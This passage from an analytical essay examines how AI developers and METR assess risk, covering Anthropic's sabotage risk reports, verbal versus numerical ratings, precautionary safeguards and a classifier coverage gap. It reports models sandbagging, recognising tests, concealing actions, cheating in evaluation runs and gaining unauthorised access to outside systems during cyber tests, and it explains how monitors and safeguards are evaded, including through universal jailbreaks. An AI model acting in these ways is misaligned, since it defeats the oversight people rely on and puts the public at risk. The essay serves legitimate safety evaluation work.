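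Slow harms are no easier to stop than fast ones if the monitor misses them. For example, reinforcement learning might gradually teach a model to conceal misbehaviour without triggering an alert at any point in the run. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warns that people's ability to monitor frontier models is degrading, and that the industry does not yet know how to develop models safely without it. OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff the week before they wrote this in October 2026, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They were in dispute with the company, but they also quote its chief scientist, Pachocki, as saying that the ability to monitor models' written reasoning is "fragile" and getting worse.

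If they are right, a stopping rule can become less effective even if its wording stays the same. If the share of dangerous runs halted in time fell from 90% to 60% in the earlier calculation, the chance of a dangerous model that nobody stops in time would rise from 0.5–5% to 2–20%. The invented approval therefore includes a condition on the monitor's miss rate, although the critic's objection to staged attempts applies to that condition too. OpenAI wants the first safety check shared between companies to cover how well people can monitor a model, but its proposal doesn't specify what a company would have to show to pass.

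## Ratings such as "very low but not negligible"

After gathering its evidence, a developer has to state a conclusion that other people can act on. Anthropic has published the fullest series of such conclusions about misalignment, stated in words. From October 2025 it rated the risk of its models helping to cause a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible", with small variations. In August 2026 it changed the rating to "low".

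"Very low but not negligible" sets an upper and a lower bound on the risk without giving a number for either. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, somebody has to keep a risk that is not negligible under control. That reading needs a threshold for concern. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it met a threshold fixed in advance.

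### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to argue, for models beyond a certain capability, that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic (2025) practiced making such an argument for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began. The pilot covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research or copy itself to an outside server.

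The top-level claim was that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Three claims about the model supported it:

| Claim about Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's caveat |
|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work | Without its experience of similar models, Anthropic would be "somewhat more concerned about sandbagging" |
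| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | "We lack high confidence in our elicitation", meaning that testers may not have drawn out its full ability |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable across interactions | It "may still take clearly-misaligned actions in rare isolated contexts" |

Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals and the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected, and "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment. A reader cannot tell which phrase expresses more confidence. Anthropic did not think the general claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine specific pathways to harm. It gave no precise probability because it thought the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one.

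METR had unusually good access when it reviewed the pilot. It saw the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of capability. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and interviewed key employees. Anthropic revised the pilot in response, and the number of significant issues on METR's list fell from six to three.

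In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main doubt was that the second claim covers only complex tasks. A model may need so little reasoning to recognise a test and behave well in it that it could do so without writing anything a monitor could read. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. The possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed with the rating because experience with earlier models suggested the problem was unlikely, and Opus 4 was not capable enough for the problem to create much risk.

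METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Without that information, readers know that some risk remains but not what would raise it above "very low".

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the same rating in February 2026 for a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes four supporting claims. Three of them concern "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which a model would pursue consistently across many situations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each claim:

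| Anthropic's claim | Does METR agree? | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals | Mostly | Significant issues |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Yes | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
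| Its limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Yes | Significant issues |

Anthropic hedged most of this itself. It ruled out coherent dangerous goals "with high but not perfect confidence". It was less sure about context-dependent misalignment, in which a model pursues a dangerous goal only in narrow circumstances, and assumed that rare forms might exist undiscovered. It called the model's possible ability to recognise tests the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. Anthropic's automatic monitors did not cover customers' use or every internal use, and nobody had tested them end to end.

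One of Anthropic's tests asks the model to complete a harmful side task while appearing to work only on something else. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model trying this for real would almost certainly get caught, but added that the test did not provide strong evidence. A second test examined whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but it went badly enough that Anthropic put no confidence in the results.

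METR had access to five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. The first of METR's two major objections was that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often the model recognised them or how that affected its behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that made it suspect there was more to find. In its own measurements, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

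METR's second objection was that little evidence put an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

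These objections bear on three of the eight pathways to harm that Anthropic examined: the model quietly underperforming on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or skewing government decisions. For these three, Anthropic's strongest argument was that the model had no inclination to cause the harm. METR singled them out as the pathways where the case was weakened, because that argument depends on the alignment assessment.

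METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It defines a "significant" issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and it found no issue more serious than that. Under Assurance 2.0, METR's uncertainty about the third claim would leave the top-level claim unsupported if the argument needs the third claim. Anthropic said that none of its first three claims was sufficient alone, but also that its findings on alignment, capabilities and safeguards were all essential for most of the pathways.

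METR was therefore agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion more than with its argument. METR can distinguish between the two, since its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" rating, for automated research.

### What weeks of public use add

METR agreed partly because of evidence from outside the argument. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already "been publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

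How much evidence those weeks provide depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause a visible incident during them. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% chance that the model has dangerous goals, and thinks such a model would have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within a few weeks. If those weeks pass without one, the chance that the model has dangerous goals falls to about 2.6%. If a dangerous model would have only a 10% chance of causing a visible incident, the reviewer's estimate falls only to about 4.5%.

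Public use is best at exposing frequent misbehaviour and abilities that testers missed, because so many people try different things. It is much worse at exposing a model that delays misbehaving. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months after release, though it thinks current models are very unlikely to do so without earlier failures giving a warning.

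A safety case written before training cannot contain any of this evidence. The nearest substitute is the previous model's record. Anthropic also used this, arguing that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to be reassuring. METR, which had private information about how the two models differed in scale and training, thought the changes were too large for that record to provide strong assurance. It wanted evidence from experiments in which similar changes had left a model's alignment intact.

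In the pilot, Anthropic left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after release so that the argument could also apply to later models. A safety case for a training run would also have to do without post-release evidence, and it could not use the pilot's other evidence, which came from tests of a finished model.

Anthropic also listed circumstances that would put the Opus 4.6 assessment in doubt for a later model. They include:

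- at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous model
- an improvement in reasoning worth three months of progress at the early-2025 pace
- a score above 60% on the hidden side-task test
- a use in which fewer than 25 technical staff have any real view of what the model does.

The list partly addresses METR's complaint about the pilot, because readers can see from it what would invalidate the rating. It also shows why a developer cannot carry the rating over to its next frontier run. Such a run is meant to produce a large improvement, which is one of the things on the list.

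### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of it had concealed what they were doing.

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. The argument is more formal than in the earlier reports. Anthropic divides the risk it covers into three parts:

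risk = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Pervasive misalignment would show up across a broad range of situations. Each of the three parts is then a product:

probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in these formulas with words:

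| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If they had such abilities, the absence of bad signs would be little reassurance. Two more claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

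In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) calls the formulas accounting identities, true by definition but hard to use. Verbal ratings make them even harder to use. In the second row of the table, one reader might understand "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance that the misalignment exists and safeguards fail to prevent a catastrophe from it. Another might understand them as 10% and 50%, which leaves a 5% chance. Both readings are reasonable, but the second chance is 25 times the first.

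Anthropic lists four limitations. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might recognise tests more often than it believes. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Finally, "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". The last is the most serious for a decision about training, because such a change would come from a larger run.

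According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured external test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test, which gave it internet access by design. In all these cases the testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

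The August rating for misalignment was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised it from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Cybersecurity drove this change but has no chapter or rating of its own in Anthropic's report, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. thezvi quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but the company chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

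METR also reviewed this chapter, but with far less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic again had the right to veto publication.

### Does the rating measure risk or confidence?

Greater uncertainty can justify a higher risk rating. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the total risk accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and one in 100 if they are not. A reader who is 95% sure that the arguments are sound should put the total risk at about one in 1,700. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the total more than triples, to about one in 480, even though the risk if the arguments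 are sound is still one in 10,000.

On this reading, Anthropic was consistent. Its arguments supported "very low", and the total risk, allowing for those arguments being wrong, was "low". But a reader who sees only the word cannot tell whether it describes the risk the arguments support or the total. In April, Anthropic kept the same word even though it judged that the risk had risen. In August it changed the word while saying that its arguments probably still supported the old one. The ratings therefore do not show how much the risk rose, or when.

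The incidents probably also weakened the arguments. Anthropic claims that its safeguards would probably stop known and context-dependent misalignment from causing a catastrophe, which depends on noticing bad behaviour early. thezvi objects that Anthropic did not notice the incidents in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. Anthropic could reply that the claim is mainly about its internal use of models, where it has more monitoring than in an outside company's test environment. That distinction is fair, but Anthropic's statement that the arguments "likely" still held was provisional, because the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident when it published the rating.

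thezvi has a second objection, which doesn't depend on the incidents. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if that risk counts towards the total, the total was never "very low". Anthropic might answer that it had set engineered misalignment aside and was rating only the kind that emerges naturally. Or it might have used "low" as an ordinary adjective there and as a formal grade elsewhere. If so, readers have no way to know when the word is a grade.

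Other fields avoid some of this confusion by rating likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, has one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for how much confidence the evidence deserves. Anthropic could have written in August that it still thought the risk very low, but with less confidence than before. An executive would still need a single overall judgement to make a decision, but could see that confidence had fallen and that a thorough investigation of the incidents might restore it. New safeguards would lower the risk itself.

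### What readers take the words to mean

None of the three ratings comes with a probability range. Anthropic declined to give a precise estimate in the pilot and stated the Opus 4.6 rating only in words. After reading the August report, thezvi did not think a strict definition separated "very low" from "low" or "medium", and expected any conclusion to be "kind of vibey".

Even careful readers can use these words loosely. In its review of the pilot, METR agreed in the summary that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "low" and in the main text that it was "very low". METR evidently saw no important difference between the two ratings, but ten months later a change from one to the other was news.

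Anthropic also applied its rating for Opus 4.6 to two risks. One was the risk its own systems added to the risk from other developers' systems. The other was the industry-wide risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If there were five such developers of similar size, the second risk would be roughly five times the first, so a rating that fits both has to cover a wide range.

The rating "very low but not negligible" could cover a wide range of probabilities. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year, and Greenblatt's target is a 0.25% chance of existential disaster over a company's life. Someone could give both the same rating, even though the second figure is 25,000 times the first. The two figures do, however, cover different periods and harms.

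The best-known study of such phrases began after American intelligence analysts warned in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, told a State Department official that he meant about a 65% chance of an attack. The official had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the wording, what chance they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed giving each phrase a fixed numerical range, and later called analysts who liked the idea "mathematicians" and those who disliked it "poets".

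Readers also tend to overestimate the small probabilities that words such as "rare" are meant to convey. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues in Leeds told heart patients about possible side effects of their medicine. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect put its likelihood at 18% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 0.04%, put it at 2.1%. Patients given the number still overestimated the risk, but by much less. An ordinary reader may therefore take "very low" to mean a far greater danger than the author intended.

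Publishing definitions of verbal ratings may not be enough to make readers interpret them correctly. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers' probability estimates were too close to 50%, even when they could look up the official definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the words in each sentence worked better.

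Words also direct attention. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a friend with migraine should try an expensive treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when doctors said there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when doctors called its success "quite uncertain". Yet people put both phrases at roughly the same probability, around 30%.

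In Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible", the first half draws attention to the likelihood that no catastrophe will happen, and the second to the chance that one might. An executive who wants to continue a training run and a colleague who wants to stop it can each quote the half that supports their position. They may disagree about the decision without finding out whether they disagree about the risk.

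### The case for words and the case for numbers

The argument for using words is that giving a number would imply knowledge nobody has. If Anthropic's staff could not agree on a probability, printing "0.3%" would hide their disagreement. People also repeat numbers without their caveats, as they did with the "three in a million" figure from the Trinity story.

This objection is strong against a single precise figure but weaker against a range. A developer that cannot choose between 0.1% and 3% can report that range, and readers can see from its width how uncertain the developer is. If its staff disagree, it can publish the spread of their estimates. Anyone who calls a risk "very low" must already believe it is below some level, and could state that level without claiming to know the risk more precisely.

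Numbers can also be used in calculations. Anthropic's August argument multiplies and adds quantities, which nobody can do with "somewhat likely" and "low". Numbers make comparison possible too. If two companies both rate their risk "very low", a regulator cannot tell which is more dangerous, or even whether they disagree. If one company gave a figure ten times the other's, the regulator could at least ask why.

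Outsiders can test numerical probabilities against events in a way they cannot test ratings such as "unlikely", though this helps least with the catastrophe itself. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% will almost certainly see no disaster whether the true figure is 0.1% or 2%. But it can forecast smaller events that would reveal a weakness in its argument, such as a model gaining access to an outside computer during a test. Suppose it makes ten such forecasts at 5% each and three of the events happen. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, three or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so outsiders would have good reason to think the company too optimistic.

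The two forms can also work together. For the invented training run, the team might write:

- The risk of a break-in to outside computers during the next four weeks is very low, which here means between 0.1% and 1%.
- Our confidence in that range is moderate, because people wrote all the staged escape attempts.
- There is a 10% chance that the monitor will miss more than 3% of the new attempts we stage next week.

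The team can check the third statement within days. If the monitor misses more than 3%, the reviewers should revise the first two statements before the run continues.

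## Treating a capability as present when it cannot be ruled out

Under precautionary treatment, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can apply the safeguards it would use if the capability were present. In the safety case, a control argument then replaces the inability argument. For example, the developer has to show that its safeguards would stop people who tried to use the model to make a biological weapon, but no longer has to show that the model could not help them.

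Safeguards can cost much less than proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cut the world's economic output by $13.8 trillion. If a model with a certain biological capability raised the yearly chance of a comparable disaster by one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about $1.4 billion a year. If there is only a 10% chance that the model has the capability, the expected loss is about $140 million a year, so safeguards that cost $20 million a year and prevent half of it are worth buying. Going without them would be justified only if the developer could lower the 10% to about 3%, which tests of a model's knowledge can rarely do. This calculation applies only if somebody has already worked out how to build the safeguards.

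### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its safety framework required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, but had not determined whether it was.

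The best evidence came from a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The results, as Anthropic later summarised them, were:

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
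| With Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold Anthropic had set, which was 2.8 times the internet-only score. However, the internet-only score was 25%, so the threshold was 70%, which is well within Opus 4's margin of error. Taken at face value, that margin runs from 2.0 to 3.0 times the internet-only score. The top of Sonnet 4's range is only 2.1 times, and Anthropic released that model under the older ASL-2 protections.

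Other evidence was just as hard to interpret. Every participant in the trial still made critical errors. Some outside testers said Opus 4's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before, but Deloitte's biosecurity staff found mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It also paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, phrasings that reliably get requests past the safeguards. To prevent theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

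One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. With a limit of ten megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. The security controls are the more important half for a training run, since a thief can steal a checkpoint long before the model has any customers.

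Anthropic had decided on all this before it knew how Opus 4 would turn out. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it expected the next one to come near the threshold and began preparing the stronger protections. Its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. A developer can make that kind of decision before a training run starts, when it has no finished model to test.

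### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies it as "High" in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The tests gave mixed results. On questions about correcting laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier OpenAI models but worse than the median human expert. On questions about practical know-how, it beat a score that only one in five experts with doctorates exceeded, but fell short of what experts achieved by consensus. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts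 found that it could reduce days of research to minutes, but that its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI was cautious because small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was slightly better. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor may never see a jump large enough to worry about, even though five successive improvements of 15% double the original figure.

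OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices. People with scientific training outside biology took written tests about two biological agents, with and without the product. Their average score rose from 45% to 51% on one test and fell from 38% to 37% on the other. OpenAI checked whether the improvement exceeded a benchmark for a large effect and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values that close to 1 are evidence that the effect was smaller than the benchmark, since testing the opposite claim would give about 0.05 and 0.01. A moderate effect remains possible. The participants also used a pre-release version of the product with its refusals still in place, so their scores may reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge in the model.

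The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from expert testers. A fast classifier then flagged 96% of conversations about biology and passed them to a slower monitor, which caught 84% of the dangerous material in its own difficult test set. If the layers fail independently, only about 2.4% of the testers' prompts would produce an unsafe answer that gets past all of them. If the prompts that defeat the training also defeat the monitors, the figure could be as high as 12.1%.

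Averages like these are a poor measure of the risk from a universal jailbreak, which gets past every layer repeatedly. AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and acknowledged that others might be found after release. It considered that risk small enough because such attacks are hard to find, it bans people who seek dangerous content, and it pays researchers to report new attacks.

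NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying the model as "High" without definitive evidence of risk. OpenAI later classified gpt-5-thinking the same way.

### How precaution changes later tests

Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for every model of similar or greater general ability. It now runs its expensive human trials only on weaker models, to decide whether they need the protections. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its table of evidence still used the trial results for Opus 4.

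This is a sensible way to spend money on testing, but the old trial cannot show whether Opus 4.6 is far more helpful to an attacker than Opus 4 was. The size of that help determines how much harm a single safeguard failure could do. In February Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed" by Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, and experts disagreed about how much laboratory success depends on unwritten know-how.

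By 2026 the harder question was whether a model could help expert attackers create new weapons worse than any known disease. In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet do this and called the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic then changed its threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August it said its models might give these attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

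A developer can remove doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold by redefining the threshold. thezvi accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts for its newer model Mythos 5, but adds that the company took the danger very seriously in practice and put strict classifiers on everything biological. The new threshold may well describe the worst danger better, but outsiders can't use a threshold to tell when the danger has arrived if it moves as models approach it.

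### Sixteen employees and the automation of research

Anthropic settled a different doubt about Opus 4.6 without adding safeguards. The doubt was whether AI could automate research and development, especially AI research. Anthropic worries that this could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals would gain control of powerful new technology. It thinks the stakes may be higher here than in any of its other risk categories.

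Most of its tests had become too easy to be useful, a problem that researchers call saturation. On one internal set of machine-learning tasks, Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the maximum on most of them. On another, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. A score above the line does not prove that the model is as good as such a researcher. It means only that the test can no longer show that it isn't, which is roughly where Anthropic had found itself with Opus 4 and biology:

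| | Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 2.53 | 0.613 |
| Anthropic's line | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Side of the line | Below | Above |
| Anthropic's conclusion | It could not rule out the capability | The model lacked the capability |
| What followed | ASL-3 protections | Continued monitoring |

For AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. By the company's count, none of them thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

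METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the survey's most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance of crossing a catastrophic-risk threshold within three months at 40%, which is not very low, they could all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

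METR graded this objection as significant, and gave the same grade to its doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work, which came from its earlier experiments with software developers. It treated several other weaknesses as minor:

- The sample was small.
- The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule the capability out.
- The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

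METR also listed as minor its earlier worry that Anthropic's follow-ups had pressured five of the staff, and it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

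METR also questioned the argument around the survey. A model that cannot replace researchers completely could still speed research up dramatically, for instance by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence.

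METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's case for the rating is stronger than Anthropic's, but much of the evidence for it became available only after release. By the time METR finished its review in April 2026, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

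### Automated research in August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", and Webull reports that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than it had been in earlier reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats the rating as unchanged, but the summary table in February gave it as "very low". The February chapter on automated research used both "low" and "very low".

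A newer test gave Anthropic more evidence than the survey had. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is about 22 points short of that, but it scored eight points above the previous best.

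The claim had also become easier to defend. In February Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. In August it claimed that its models could not fully substitute for its entire research staff, including senior staff. thezvi notes that by then a substantial number of engineers thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Similar answers in the February survey would have undermined the February claim.

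Anthropic also tracks how fast it makes progress, and its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the earlier pace. The Next Web reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, and that the company considered its research significantly faster as a result but not yet twice as fast. This measure fills a gap METR had found, because it covers acceleration without full automation. However, it can only detect the change once it is under way, and a company that has already doubled its speed has less time to respond.

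### When the safeguard has a hole

When a developer treats a capability as present, doubt about the capability matters less than doubt about the safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first introduced the protections, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so no monitor could have detected the problem.

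A gap like this matters more than its share of traffic suggests. Suppose a classifier screens 99% of traffic and blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it screens. It would stop about 98% of dangerous requests sent at random, but none from an attacker who gets into the unscreened 1%.

Anthropic used one of its models to search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read all the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations contained material that could serve both good and bad purposes.

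The review is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the deliberate exercises. Reviewers read only 30 of those 378 conversations, and although all 30 were clean, that is statistically compatible with about 35 bad ones among the rest. Anthropic said that an attacker could probably have got a job in that kind of testing, because many of the outside companies that hired contractors screened them poorly.

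Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short. This reason depends on its view that attackers would need help over weeks or months, but Anthropic had written in February that it could not be confident of that. thezvi disagrees, arguing that an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer.

The gap also undermined the February assessment. In it, Anthropic listed the people it exempted from the classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, users with American security clearances, and a few hundred others. It examined eight ways an attacker might get help from a model, and considered stolen weights, black markets and misuse of the exemptions. It overlooked the risk from its contractor platforms, which gave unfiltered access to about five times as many people as the largest company exemption.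 In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this was a deductiveness doubt that nobody had identified.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it revised the February rating to "low" and, by thezvi's account, rated the current risk low but not negligible. It also said that discovering a safeguard had been off unnoticed for eleven months made other unknown gaps more likely. This inference is right because the lapse is evidence about how the company checks its safeguards in general, and fixing one gap does not fix those checks.

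Precaution also creates pressure to grant exemptions. OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch as much as possible, and on its difficult test set about 35% of what the slower monitor flagged was harmless. Blocking that much legitimate work hinders biologists, so both companies planned or granted exemptions for trusted users. Each exemption is reasonable, but the safety case then has to cover the screening and computer security of everyone who receives one.

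### Where no stronger safeguard is ready

Anthropic could treat Opus 4 as dangerous because it had spent months preparing protections that left the model useful to nearly everyone. This approach suits biological misuse because the dangerous requests are a fairly narrow group, which a company can block without blocking most customers.

Automated research has no such narrow group of requests. The dangerous requests are the ordinary ones that Anthropic's own staff make when they ask the model to write code and run experiments, so a classifier that blocked them would also stop the staff's normal work. thezvi quotes the measures Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, which include ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, complete logs of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of the models' alignment.

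These projects were not close to complete in August 2026, and the existing protections for model weights were not designed to stop theft by states. thezvi argues that even the finished list would be inadequate, because better security prevents theft but does nothing about progress that is too fast for society to handle. This objection is strong against the security projects, but full logs and alignment checks would at least help with models that pursue their own goals.

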